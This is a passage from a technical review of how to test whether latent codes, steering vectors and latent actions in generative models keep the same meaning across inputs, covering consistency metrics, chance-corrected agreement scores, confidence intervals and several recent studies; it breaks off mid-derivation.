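| 1, 1 | In pairs, spaces | Left to right, no spaces |

In the first generator, a alone determines the procedure, so a is consistent. It isn't restricted, because changing a while b stays fixed also changes the spacing. In the second generator, changing a changes only the procedure, so a is restricted. It isn't consistent, because a = 0 produces left-to-right addition with one value of b and pairwise addition with the other. Both generators produce the same four outputs equally often.

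The second generator is a relabelled code in another form. If b is instead a feature of the list, such as whether the first number is odd, a swaps its labels on half of the lists. A tester who worked on one list at a time would find the code perfectly restricted and miss the swap. Checking consistency detects relabelling, as long as the tester redraws the input along with the rest of the code.

Shu and colleagues also define a score between 0 and 1. It divides the average squared change in the consistency test by the average squared change between two unrelated draws, and subtracts the result from 1. (They write it for encoders, but it carries over to generators.) Suppose a code with two equally likely values swaps its labels on a share e of the lists. Two random lists under the same code get different procedures with probability 2e(1 − e), while two unrelated solutions differ with probability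 1/2. The score is therefore

1 − 4e(1 − e) = (1 − 2e)²,

which is 0.64 when a tenth of the lists are swapped, 0.36 when a fifth are swapped and 0 when half are. A generator that disobeys the code at random on a share e of solutions gets the same score, so this test too needs repeated solutions for each list.

The words "given a" in the definition suit properties that are correlated in the data, such as size and colour, but they cause a problem for models with an input. If the input is part of the rest, drawing it given A means drawing lists for which the router proposes A. Those lists are all odd, so the ignored code from the start of this section would pass as consistent. Shu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the code can be recovered from the output, which rules out an ignored code. That assumption may not hold in a conditional model, so the tester should draw the inputs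 independently of the code.

Consistency and restrictiveness often occur together in practice. Shu and colleagues trained 864 image models with supervision that targeted one or the other for a single property, and the two scores were strongly correlated. Because the supervision couldn't explain the correlation, they attribute it to the tendencies of the networks. They suspect it has led other researchers to mistake consistency for full disentanglement. In an existing library of more than 10,000 trained models, they found one whose code was consistent but not restricted for object colour, and another with the reverse pattern. All of these scores come from the encoder version of the test, which fixes a property of the image and checks whether the inferred code stays the same, so they are only indirect evidence about how generators respond to codes.

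Shu and colleagues also prove a result about training on pairs of examples that share one property, without labels for its value. If a model matches the distribution of these pairs exactly, the corresponding part of its code is consistent for that property, but it may not be restrictive.

### Symbols, spoken words and driving skills

Kaiser and Bengio (2018), in *Discrete Autoencoders for Sequence Models*, tested consistency by hand in a text model. Their encoder compresses a passage into a short sequence of symbols, each with 65,536 possible values, and a Transformer generates the passage from them. In one model, each symbol covered 32 characters. They drew four symbols at random and got a sentence about goods and agricultural policy. They then put a copy of the second symbol in third place, expecting a phrase to appear twice. The new sentence repeated the phrase "EUR 50.00 per night", but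 the original sentence contained no prices. When they changed the first symbol, a different phrase repeated. They concluded that a symbol's meaning can depend on the symbols before it.

Their second model used a simpler encoder that computed each symbol from eight characters, without seeing the surrounding text. One symbol now produced the word "gallery" after three different random openings. The output still depended partly on context, which the generator could use even though the encoder couldn't see it. Another symbol, for example, produced phrases that ended in "threat" but began with different words.

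The more stable symbols were also less useful for prediction. Kaiser and Bengio measured the share of a code's available bits that reduced the prediction loss, which was 59% for the first model and 35% for the second. The two models also compressed the text by different amounts, so the encoder's view may not explain the whole difference. The evidence about meaning comes from a handful of decoded sentences, which show that relabelling happens but not how often.

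*Modeling speech recognition and synthesis simultaneously* (Beguš and Zhou, 2022) reports firmer numbers for a speech model. Beguš and Zhou used the InfoGAN design, in which a second network must recover the code from the generator's output. They trained the generator on about 500 recordings of each of eight English words. One version had a code with eight separate values, and another had a three-bit code, which also gives eight combinations. They generated 100 sounds for each code in each version, 1,600 in all, and a phonetician who was not an author wrote down which word, if any, each sound contained.

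Some codes almost always produced the same word. In the eight-valued version, one code produced "greasy" every time. The code for "water" produced that word 96% of the time in the same version and 99% in the three-bit version. These are the best results, however, and Beguš and Zhou give no comparable percentages for the other words. They also set the active code variables to 3, well outside the training range, because extreme values make a code's effect easier to hear. The percentages may therefore overstate how consistently the codes work at ordinary values.

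Beguš and Zhou then trained a version with nine bits on 508 words and combined a probe with a sweep. In the recovery network, three bits were associated with words that begin with an "s" sound. Of the words to which the network gave zeros for all three bits, 47.9% began with "s", compared with 5.0% of those given three ones. To test the generator, they raised these three bits together from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.2 for each of 20 random settings of the other variables, which they held fixed during the sweep. In 11 of the 20 sweeps, an initial "s" was present at zero and disappeared as the bits increased. In about 8 of those 11, the loss of "s" was the only major change.

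The sweep confirms that the bits affect the generator, which the association alone could not show. The effect is far from a fixed rule, since the success rate was 55%, and with only 20 sets the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 77%. Restrictiveness is weaker still, since the clean change occurred in about 8 of the 20 sets.

Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) measured restrictiveness in a model of human driving in *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling*. Their main data set has 1,545 simulated laps by 95 people. The model gives each person a code divided into six slices, for skills such as vehicle handling and gaze control. During training, the researchers sometimes replaced one slice of a person's code with the same slice from someone else's. The predicted driving then had to match the other person's measurements for that skill.

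They evaluated the slices with three measures. The Alignment Ratio is similar to a probe because it compares how well a slice predicts its own skill measurements with how well it predicts others. The other two use interventions. The Targeted Change Index checks whether swapping a slice mainly changes the intended driving features. The Relative Influence Ratio compares how much a feature changes when its own slice is changed with how much it changes when other slices are. The table gives the racing results, with standard errors in parentheses. The constrained autoencoder is a rival method that uses the skill measurements to shape its code.

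| Method | Alignment Ratio | Targeted Change Index | Relative Influence Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.25 (0.79) | 0.93 (0.06) | 2.11 (0.46) |
| Without swaps in training | 1.24 (0.08) | 0.89 (0.10) | 1.76 (0.19) |
| Plain autoencoder | 1.05 (0.14) | 0.78 (0.06) | 1.61 (0.32) |
| Constrained autoencoder | 2.40 (0.17) | 0.63 (0.03) | 1.56 (0.28) |

The constrained autoencoder has more than twice the Alignment Ratio of the plain one but a lower Targeted Change Index. Its slices predict the right skills better, but changing them has less selective effects. Removing the swaps substantially reduces the Alignment Ratio. Schrum and colleagues claim the same for the other two measures, but those differences are small compared with their standard errors. In a smaller test on baseball swings, the Targeted Change Index hardly distinguished the methods, ranging only from 0.128 to 0.146.

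Neither intervention measure would detect relabelling. Changing a slice could make one driver brake earlier and another brake later, and the slice would still look perfectly selective as long as only braking changed.

### Steering directions that work in reverse

Researchers have tested consistency on a larger scale with steering vectors. A steering vector is a direction in a language model's hidden states, found after training and added during generation to promote a concept or behaviour. It isn't a latent code, because the model never learned to take it as an input, but people also expect it to have the same effect on every input.

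*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) measured how steering vectors change the logit difference, which is the model's score for the desired answer minus its score for the undesired one. On average, the vectors moved this difference in the intended direction, but it moved the opposite way for 29% to 43% of inputs, depending on the type of prompt used to find the vector. A closely related later paper, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), reports a range of 3% to 50%, depending on the data set.

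A vector's mean effect can hide the inputs on which its effect reverses. If a vector raises the gap by 3 on 65% of inputs and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the mean effect is still an increase of 1.25. For the two-valued code, assuming that reversing the vector reverses the effect, a reversal rate of 29% leaves 0.13 bits of information about which way the answer will move, and a rate of 43% leaves only 0.01 bits. A reversed effect on the gap doesn't always change the answer, so the behaviour may be less erratic than these figures suggest.

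The 2025 paper also found that steering vectors had larger and more reliable effects when the differences used to compute them pointed in similar directions. Researchers compute a vector by averaging the differences between hidden states for examples that do and don't show the behaviour, so they can check for disagreement among those differences, a warning sign, before they steer.

Shafran and Geva explain why the same direction can work on one input and fail on another. Let h be the model's hidden state at some layer, v the vector added to it, and p the model's next-token probabilities. Shafran and Geva represent a concept by a set of associated tokens, where r is 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others. The total probability of these tokens measures how strongly the model expresses the concept.

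A small step v changes the logits by about Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to h. Probabilities must sum to 1, so a token gains only if its logit rises by more than the average:

Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ · [(Jv)ᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ(Jv)ⱼ].

Adding this up over the concept's tokens gives a covariance, which is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

change in concept probability ≈ Cov_p(r, Jv) = σ_p(Jv) · σ_p(r) · Corr_p(r, Jv).

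All three factors weight tokens by their current probability. The first, capacity, measures how much the step changes the logits overall. The second, responsiveness, equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the current probability of the concept's tokens. It is 0.5 when P is 0.5 and about 0.03 when P is 0.001, so the same push has about 16 times less effect at the lower probability. The third, alignment, measures whether the logits that rise belong to the concept. If it is negative, the vector suppresses the concept it was supposed to promote.

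The formula was tested on 50 concepts in four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral). Capacity was concentrated in a median of 23 to 47 effective directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the hidden state's dimensions. Responsiveness was also a tight constraint. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already in the top 2.5%. Random directions showed the same pattern, so the context seems to impose the limit.

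The alignment results are the most direct evidence on whether a direction keeps its meaning across texts. For each concept, Shafran and Geva took eight neutral texts and calculated the direction that would best promote the concept in each one. They then tried each direction in the other texts, where it achieved at most 40% of the alignment of the text's own best direction, and less than 10% in early layers. This is a demanding test, because a direction optimised for one text will depend on features that other texts lack. An ordinary steering vector is averaged over many texts and may well transfer better.

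They also examined such ordinary vectors in 16,000 passages of web text. They counted each of the three factors (capacity, responsiveness and alignment) as high in its top quarter of values and low in its bottom quarter. Compared with cases where all three were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse it. Some of this follows from the algebra, because the predicted effect is the product of the factors, so a small factor makes it small. The experiment also shows that the approximation holds for steps of realistic size and that unfavourable conditions are common, with exactly one factor low in roughly 26% to 31% of the cases they kept.

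A linear probe finds a direction that separates text with a concept from text without it, and that direction can also serve as a steering vector. In their last experiment, Shafran and Geva compared ordinary probes with "causal probes", which were restricted to the 128 directions of highest average capacity. The restriction reduced median classification accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%, but it raised the median steering score, which combines concept expression and fluency, by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. Much of what an ordinary probe uses therefore lies in directions that hardly affect the output. Causal probes often only matched a simpler method, the difference between average hidden states with and without the concept, so the experiment is more useful for diagnosing probes than for improving steering.

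### Codes the generator has never met

An intervention can push the generator into conditions absent from its training, where its response may reveal little about normal operation. Extreme values are the obvious case, as in the speech model. In Shafran and Geva's experiments, previously unlikely tokens gained substantial probability only at high steering strengths, where the text was losing fluency. A tester who saw only the strong interventions would conclude that the vector has an effect that it lacks at usable strengths.

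An ordinary value can also be unfamiliar to the generator when paired with a particular input. If the router proposes A for odd lists and almost never for even ones, the generator has had little training on A with even lists. If it then adds in pairs when given A and an even list, the tester can't tell whether A has a second meaning on even lists or the generator is handling an unfamiliar combination badly.

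One precaution is to set only codes to which the router assigns reasonable probability for the input, say at least 5%. This keeps the test within familiar conditions, but it leaves out every list on which the router gives one code nearly all the probability. Another is to report the share of outputs that are still valid solutions, and to repeat the test at ordinary values whenever extreme ones give a striking result. Schrum and colleagues address the problem during training, when the swaps expose the model to unusual combinations of slices. But no real lap exists for a swapped code, so they have to use a learned predictor of skill measurements to check whether the resulting driving is right.

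How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the test. If the goal is only to label the codes that occur in normal use, the model's behaviour under unfamiliar, forced combinations is irrelevant. That behaviour does matter if the goal is to exclude left-to-right addition by blocking A, because the block forces the model to use B on lists where the router would have chosen A.

### Effects on tokens and effects on strategies

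Shafran and Geva's formula concerns small steps and a fixed set of tokens, which suits a concept such as refusal better than a procedure. When a model adds the list 3, 7, 2, 8 and has written 3+7=10, it continues with "2" if it is adding in pairs and with "10" if it is adding left to right. On the list 1, 1, 4, 6, it first writes 1+1=2, and continuing with "2" shows that it is adding left to right. Because the same token marks different procedures on the two lists, no fixed set of tokens can represent either procedure.

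Shafran and Geva extend the formula to later positions by adding up the effect on each token, but their calculation keeps the text in between unchanged. A strategy affects the solution mostly by changing that text. Suppose a code raises the probability of pairwise addition from 50% to 90%. The choice happens at one token, and the text so far determines everything after it. The sum includes a change of 0.4 at that token and nothing later, although the code changes the rest of the solution in 40% of cases. A code that raised the probability of a space by 0.1 at each of ten places would total 1, so it would rank above the pairwise addition code.

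An experiment by Shafran and Geva partly answers this objection. They let the models write up to 50 tokens freely and steered only a quarter of the positions. Choosing the positions with the highest predicted effect gave better scores than choosing at random in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44.2% on average. Token-level predictions therefore carry over to short passages, at least for concepts a judge can recognise from the wording.

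Testing how a code affects the procedure does not require derivatives. The tester can set the code, let the model write the whole solution, and classify the procedure from the written steps. This also works for discrete codes, which have no small step between A and B. Each data point requires a full generation, and the classifier must recognise the procedure whatever numbers are in the list. For addition, a short program can do this because the order of the sums identifies the procedure.

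## Does the same code produce the same strategy on another problem?

A transfer test draws a code for one problem, reuses it on another, and checks whether the model follows the same strategy on both. Altabaa and Lafferty call their version Analogical Consistency. It works as follows:

1. Draw a problem x, such as the list 3, 7, 2, 8.
2. Draw a code z from the router for x.
3. Generate a solution y from x and z.
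4. Draw a related problem x′, such as the list 5, 1, 4, 6.
5. Generate a solution y′ from x′ and the same z.
6. Classify the strategies of y and y′.
7. Repeat with new problems and codes, and report the share of pairs in which the two strategies match.

Suppose the code produced pairwise addition on the first list. If the second solution begins 5+1=6, 4+6=10, it is also pairwise and counts as a match. If it begins 5+1=6, 6+4=10, it is left to right and counts as a mismatch.

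The tester compares two solutions, so nobody has to work out which code value stands for which strategy. The test therefore suits continuous codes, where the same value never comes up twice by chance. The codes come from the router, so the score applies to the codes that users will get. The tester also picks x′ without regard to z, which exposes a generator that ignores the code and chooses the procedure from the list.

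Having several codes for the same strategy doesn't lower the score, because the test never compares different codes. For a continuous code, it measures only whether reusing exactly the same z produces the same strategy. Labeling a whole region of the code space also requires nearby points to agree, and changing z slightly before reusing it would test this.

### A benchmark with known strategies

Altabaa and Lafferty built their benchmark so that a program could classify every solution. It has six families of tasks, with three strategies each.

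| Task family | Problems | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| List summation | Four integers from 0 to 9 | Left to right; right to left; in pairs |
| Sorting | Five integers from 0 to 9 | Bubble sort; insertion sort; merge sort |
| Grid paths | Shortest paths on a 6 × 6 grid | Right first; down first; alternating |
| Linear equations | ax + b = c | Subtract then divide; divide then subtract; inverse operations |
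| Base conversion | Integers from 1 to 255 into base 2, 4, 8 or 16 | Repeated division; via binary; decomposition |
| Multi-digit addition | Two three-digit numbers | Right to left with carries; left to right with partial sums; rounding |

A model can solve 3x + 6 = 21 by first subtracting 6 to get 3x = 15, or by first dividing by 3 to get x + 2 = 7. Different strategies can also start the same way. On the list 5, 2, 8, 1, 4, bubble sort and merge sort pass through the same first two arrangements.

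Each training example combines a random problem with one of the three strategies, chosen with equal odds, and a fixed program writes out the solution. A parser later checks that the steps in the model's own solutions are valid and identifies the strategy. The model doesn't receive the strategy labels during training.

On some problems, different strategies produce the same output, so the parser can't tell them apart. If right-to-left addition starts with the last number, both sequential procedures solve the list 3, 7, 7, 3 by writing 3+7=10, 10+7=17, 17+3=20. The same happens for every list that reads the same in both directions, which is 100 of the 10,000 lists. On the grid, all three strategies give the same path when the goal is directly to the right of the start. If the parser accepts any label that fits, these problems raise the score regardless of what the code does, so a tester should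 leave them out.

Altabaa and Lafferty first train a language model on the benchmark, which gives them a base model that mixes the strategies. They then freeze it, sample solutions from it, and train the router, generator and encoder on those samples. All three start from the base model's weights, and training adds only small adjustments to them. The main comparison uses pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, a code of 64 numbers, and all six families together.

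Another 504 diagnostic runs used base models trained from random weights. The runs cover every combination of seven task settings (each family alone, and all six together), twelve forms of the reconstruction loss, three KL weights and two schedules for the KL weight.

### Giving more weight to surprising tokens

Linear probes could decode the strategy from the base model's hidden states before Altabaa and Lafferty added a code. With standard training, the model still did not use the code, even though this information was available.

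Their alternative uses the frozen base model as a reference. Let b_t = −log p(y_t | x, y_<t) be the base model's surprisal at token t, a measure of how unexpected the token is given the problem and the solution so far. The new reconstruction loss is

R = (1/c) · Σ_t a_t · [−log g(y_t | x, z, y_<t)].

Here c is the base model's average surprisal per token over the data, and the weights are

a_t = α/T + (1 − α) · w_t,

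where T is the number of tokens and w_t is proportional to b_t raised to a power γ. A further rescaling of w_t ensures that R averages 1 when the generator ignores the code and reproduces the base model. R is therefore the fraction of the base model's weighted loss that remains once the generator has the code. The full objective adds β times the KL term.

For example, suppose a solution has 101 tokens. At one of them, the model chooses between two equally likely strategies, so the surprisal is 1 bit. The other 100 tokens are nearly certain, with an average surprisal of 0.02 bits each, unrelated to the strategy. The choice of strategy then accounts for 1 of the 3 bits of total surprisal. With weights proportional to surprisal (α = 0, γ = 1), each token contributes to the loss in proportion to the square of its surprisal. If the 100 tokens have exactly 0.02 bits each, the choice accounts for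 1/1.04, or 96%, of the loss.

Altabaa and Lafferty also ran a control with weights proportional to 1/b_t, which emphasise tokens the base model already predicts well. Every token then contributes equally to the loss, and the choice of strategy accounts for only 1/101 of it.

| Weights | Reduction in R from storing the strategy |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 |
| Proportional to surprisal | 0.96 |
| Inverse | 0.01 |

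Storing the strategy adds 1 bit to the KL term, which is a penalty of 0.69β because the loss is in nats. At β = 1, storing it lowers the total loss only with surprisal weights. At β = 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.07, so storing it also lowers the total loss with equal weights, but still not with inverse weights.

The control tests whether any uneven weighting would have helped. It weakened consistency, so the direction of the weighting matters. How much it matters depends on the base model. If the base model predicted every token with certainty except the one where the strategies diverge, that token would account for the whole loss under all three weightings. The weights make a difference because real models' predictions are slightly uncertain at many tokens.

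In runs on single families, the pure surprisal weighting, which ignores easy tokens, seems to have made the generator worse at ordinary tokens. Altabaa and Lafferty attribute this to those tokens getting too little weight in training, so they mix in some equal weight by setting α above zero.

### What the runs found

Altabaa and Lafferty report their scores in charts and prose. Besides Analogical Consistency, they measure Distributional Fidelity, the share of generated solutions that the parser accepts as valid. With the standard loss, the Qwen models had high fidelity but low consistency. The new loss and its variants kept fidelity high and made the codes consistent. In runs that started from random weights, the new losses succeeded reliably once β was small enough. Across all methods, runs with a lower surprisal-weighted loss tended to have higher consistency.

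With three equally likely strategies, a generator that ignores the code still matches one time in three, so even a low score here won't be close to zero. The charts show each method's best run across values of β. If Altabaa and Lafferty chose those runs by their consistency, the scores are somewhat inflated, and a developer without strategy labels couldn't choose runs that way.

The link between the loss and consistency is partly built into the benchmark. There are no surface details to record, so a code can hardly lower the loss without recording something about the strategy. But a code whose meaning changed from problem to problem could lower the loss just as much, so the high consistency is the more informative result. It suggests that the network's bias toward simple solutions was enough to keep codes from changing meaning arbitrarily within a family.

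### Which problems count as related

In Altabaa and Lafferty's test, x′ always comes from the same task family as x, but their multi-task model reused regions of the code space for different strategies in different families. A region that produces pairwise addition on lists might produce merge sort on sorting problems. A high score therefore shows only that the code keeps its meaning from one list to another, or from one sorting problem to another, not from lists to sorting.

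Their linear classifier could separate the strategies only when it was also given the family. This shows that the families share regions, but not that the sharing is arbitrary. Suppose one region stood for "left to right" in both list summation and multi-digit addition. The code would have a sensible common meaning, but a classifier given only the code still couldn't tell those two strategies apart.

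A transfer test could show whether a code produces the same strategy in both of these families. The tester would take codes that make the model add lists from left to right, apply them to 348 + 274, and see whether the model works from left to right more than a third of the time. Most pairs of families can't be tested this way because their strategies don't correspond. For example, sorting has no equivalent of subtracting before dividing. For any pair, the tester first has to decide which strategies count as the same.

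The choice of pairs matters within a family too. Suppose a code's two labels swap strategies whenever the first number in the list is odd. If the tester pairs lists at random, the strategies match half the time, which is no better than chance. If the tester changes only the last number, say from 3, 7, 2, 8 to 3, 7, 2, 5, the strategies always match. That perfect score supports only the claim that the last number doesn't affect the code's meaning.

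A tester can look for such rules by sorting random pairs by features of the problems. Here, pairs always match if both first numbers are odd or both are even, and never match otherwise. The overall score of 0.5 would hide this pattern.

More varied pairs support broader claims. The lists in the benchmark all have four single-digit numbers in the same format, so the results don't cover longer lists or sums described in words. But too much variation can make a mismatch hard to interpret. Pairwise addition of five numbers, for example, needs a rule for the number left over, so a mismatch might show only that the definition of the strategy is incomplete. Researchers who transfer latent actions between video scenes face a similar problem, because the same movement can look quite different in another scene.

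### Correcting the score for chance

A generator that always adds left to right, whatever the code, gets perfect scores on both main measures, consistency and Distributional Fidelity. Distributional Fidelity checks only whether solutions are valid, not whether all three strategies still occur. Altabaa and Lafferty's training makes a collapse to one strategy unlikely, because such a model would predict two-thirds of its training solutions badly. But other models may lack that protection, so a tester should always report how often each strategy occurs.

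The strategy frequencies also give the chance level. Suppose the generator ignores the code and uses strategy s with probability p(s), whatever the problem. Two solutions both use s with probability p(s)², so they match with probability

C = Σ_s p(s)².

For three equally likely strategies, C is 0.33. If the frequencies are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66, so a consistency score of 0.66 would be no evidence that the code does anything. A corrected score, where A is the observed rate of matches, is

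K = (A − C) / (1 − C).

K is 0 at the chance level and 1 when every pair matches. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two human raters, has the same form.

For the two-valued code that swaps its labels on a tenth of the lists, two solutions match if the labels are swapped on both lists or on neither. The agreement is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 and the chance level is 0.5, so the corrected score is 0.32/0.5 = 0.64. If the strategy frequencies were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the same agreement would give a corrected score of 0.47. If only one strategy ever occurs, C is 1 and K is 0/0, which is appropriately undefined because there is no variation in strategy for the code to explain.

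When the codes don't depend on the problem, there is a simple formula for how far the agreement exceeds chance. Let p(s|z) be the share of all solutions generated with code z that use strategy s. Two of these solutions, for independently drawn problems, both use s with probability p(s|z)². The average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance, so

A − C = Σ_s Var_z[p(s|z)].

When a tenth of the lists are swapped, A produces left-to-right addition 90% of the time and B produces it 10% of the time. The variance is 0.16 for each of the two procedures, so the total is 0.32, as before. If half of the lists are swapped, A and B both produce each procedure half of the time, and the variance is zero.

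The formula for C can underestimate chance agreement when related problems favour the same strategies. Pooled over all six families, there are 18 equally likely strategies, so C is 1/18, or 0.06. But x and x′ always come from the same family, so a generator that ignores the code produces matching strategies a third of the time. Computing C separately for each family fixes this, but the same problem can arise within a family. A safer way to measure the chance level is to generate another solution to x′ with a code drawn independently of z and compare it with y.

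The tester can find out why a score is low by generating a few more solutions. The tester solves x twice with z and once with the fresh code, and solves x′ once with each code. Comparing the original solution y with the other four gives the four rates in this table. The examples assume two equally likely codes and, except in the last row, two equally common procedures.

| Code | Same list, same code | New list, same code | Same list, fresh code | New list, fresh code |
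|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Swapped on a tenth of lists | 1 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Disobeyed in a tenth of solutions | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ignored, procedure random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ignored, procedure set by the list | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ignored, one procedure only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If codes separate strategies within an input, agreement on the same list is higher with the same code than with a fresh one. Cross-input consistency is the same difference measured on a new list. If agreement under the same code falls when the list changes, the code's meaning depends on the list. Analogical Consistency reports only the agreement rate for a new list with the same code. A low rate could mean that the codes swapped meanings or that the generator ignores the code and picks a procedure at random. A high rate could mean that the code is stable or that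 the generator has only one procedure.

The score also depends on how the tester treats invalid solutions. If the code is perfectly stable but a random tenth of all solutions are invalid, counting every pair with an invalid solution as a mismatch gives an agreement of 0.81, while leaving those pairs out gives 1. If the generator tends to fail when it receives a code from another problem, leaving them out would hide this. Distributional Fidelity wouldn't reveal it either, because it uses codes that the router proposed for the problem being solved. The tester should therefore report separately how many of the transferred solutions, y′, are valid.

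Average agreement can be high even when the code doesn't distinguish between rare strategies. Suppose three strategies have frequencies of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. One code value always produces the common strategy, and another produces the two rare ones with equal odds. The agreement is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the corrected score is 0.71. But when the first solution uses a rare strategy, the second matches it only half of the time. Somebody who wants to control a rare strategy therefore needs the match rate for that strategy as well as the average.

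### Confidence intervals when pairs share problems or codes

If every pair uses two new problems and a new code, the pairs are independent and the usual confidence interval for a proportion applies. With 1,000 pairs and an agreement of 0.82, the 95% interval is about ±2.4 percentage points.

Reusing each solution in many pairs saves computing time but makes this formula wrong. Suppose a tester applies one code to 50 lists, and the code swaps its labels on a tenth of them. The 50 solutions form 1,225 pairs, and treating those pairs as independent gives an interval of ±2.2 points. But the observed share of swapped lists, e, has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/50), or 0.042. The agreement is 1 − 2e(1 − e), which changes 1.6 times as fast as e when e is near 0.1. The correct interval is therefore about ±13 points, six times as wide.

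Pairs that share only a code can also be correlated, because some codes are more reliable than others. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, adapt a rule from survey sampling to estimate how many independent attempts a set of correlated ones is worth. They call it crude, but it gives a reasonable first estimate here. If n results have a correlation of ρ with one another, they count as roughly

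n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. Suppose a tester tries 20 codes on 50 pairs of lists each, and the results for each code have a correlation of 0.1. Every set of 50 then counts as 8.5 independent pairs. The 1,000 pairs are worth about 170, and the interval widens from ±2.4 to ±5.8 points.

When pairs share both lists and codes, the tester can use a bootstrap. The tester redraws the lists and the codes at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score from the solutions for those lists and codes. After this has been done many times, the middle 95% of the scores give the interval. A redrawn sample may contain the same list twice, and the tester has to leave out pairs that compare a list with itself, because a relabelled code would always agree on them.

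These intervals describe one trained model, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. The scores for the six families don't either, since all six come from the same multi-task model. To claim that one training method produces more consistent codes than another, researchers need to repeat training several times with each method.

### Strategy codes in other models

UpSkill uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to follow a strategy code, a number from 1 to N that is drawn uniformly at random and given in a short prefix to the problem. Shah and colleagues reward correct answers and also reward solutions that are more probable under their own code than under the average of all codes. The second reward is meant to increase the code's predictive usefulness, I(Y;Z|X). Relabelling the codes separately for each problem leaves that quantity unchanged, so any consistency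 across problems must come from something other than this reward.

In a small arithmetic experiment, the model received three digits and had to combine two of them to make the third. With five codes, a single code solved 39.0% of the problems on average, but 89.7% were solved by at least one of the five. Without the reward for distinct solutions, both figures were 79.3%. The codes also led to different operators, with two producing common but risky choices and the others covering the remaining operations.

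This is indirect evidence of stable meaning. If the labels changed haphazardly from problem to problem, all the codes would use any given operator about equally often overall. The low success rate of single codes is also consistent with stable meaning, since a code that always produces multiplication fails whenever no multiplication works. But operator frequencies alone can't distinguish swapped labels from random failures to follow the code. That would require the repeated solutions described above.

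The results on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, are harder to interpret. Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on correctness alone raised its success rate over five attempts by 3.8%, and adding the reward for distinct solutions raised it by 7.0%, both relative to the original model. For a Llama model, the gains were 2.8% and 3.6%. A smaller model, distilled from DeepSeek's R1, gained 5.2% when trained on correctness alone but lost 9.8% with both rewards.

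These rates count correct answers over several attempts at the same problem, so they don't show whether code 3 stands for the same method on two different problems. Shah and colleagues also observed that token-level differences tended to reflect formatting or paraphrase rather than distinct strategies. They tried a reward based on the meaning of whole solutions, but it brought no significant improvement. A transfer test would be easy to set up, since there are only five codes and they are drawn independently of the problem. Classifying the solutions would be difficult because it would require human or model judges instead of a parser.

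Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024), in *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, train their Latent Program Network to produce codes that transfer across inputs. Each training task consists of several input–output pairs produced by the same hidden program. The encoder infers a code from each pair. To predict the output for one input, the generator uses the average of the codes from the other pairs, refined by a search for a code that explains those pairs better. They leave out the pair being predicted because otherwise the encoder could copy its output into the code.

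This training penalises relabelling directly. If a two-valued code swapped its labels on a tenth of the inputs, a code inferred from one pair would give the wrong output on another pair 18% of the time. However, the penalty covers only inputs that occur together in a task. If every task used only small grids or only large ones, the same code could stand for one program on small grids and another on large grids, and training wouldn't correct it.

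A code for a program is also easier to train and test than a code for a strategy. Different programs usually give different outputs, so a wrong output shows that the code's meaning has changed, but different strategies for adding a list all give the same total. To train a strategy code in this way, a developer would need pairs of written solutions that follow the same strategy on different lists. Finding such pairs requires some knowledge of the strategies, which Altabaa and Lafferty's training method doesn't require.

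## Does a latent action mean the same thing in another scene?

In many video models, the code stands for a movement instead of a strategy. These are world models, which predict how a scene will change in response to actions, so that a robot can plan or a person can play inside the generated video. Training one normally requires a record of every key press or motor command, which most videos lack. A latent action model infers a code for each action from the video itself. A developer could then take the code for "forward" from a film of a city walk and use it in a warehouse scene, as long as it still means "forward" there.

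The encoder receives two successive frames and compresses the change between them into a code, often of 32 numbers. The generator predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. If the first frame shows a corridor, it doesn't show whether the camera will advance, retreat or turn, so the code has to supply that information. There is usually no router. After training, the codes come from other videos or from a small table that assigns a code to each real command.

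### Why one clip at a time is not enough

Training uses each code only in the clip it came from. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Olaf-World*, prove that this leaves the meaning of a code free to change between scenes. The argument is the one for relabelled strategy codes, with scenes in place of lists of numbers. For each scene c, choose any one-to-one map G_c of the code space, and replace the trained encoder E and generator D with

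E′(x_t, x_{t+1}) = G_c(E(x_t, x_{t+1}))

D′(x_t, z) = D(x_t, G_c⁻¹(z)).

Every prediction stays the same, but a code taken from scene A and used in scene B now has the effect that the code G_B⁻¹(G_A(z)) had before. If G_A changes nothing and G_B flips the sign of every number in the code, the code for "forward" in A could move the camera backward in B.

The usual VAE penalty limits the choice of maps. It pulls the codes towards a bell curve around zero, and the encoder gives each number its own independent uncertainty. Jiang and colleagues show that the only rotations and reflections of the code space generally compatible with both conditions are those that reorder the numbers and flip their signs. That still leaves about 10⁴⁵ possible maps per scene for a code of 32 numbers.

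The proof shows that relabelling does not increase the loss, but it does not show that relabelling happens. Even so, a network's preference for simple rules does little to prevent it, because the generator can easily recognise the scene from the first frame.

### Tying codes to what happens on screen

Olaf-World adds a reference that all scenes share. A pretrained video encoder, V-JEPA 2, turns each frame i into a list of features s_i, and its weights stay fixed. For a clip with K transitions, the average change in features is

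τ = (1/K) · Σ (s_{i+1} − s_i) = (s_K − s_0)/K.

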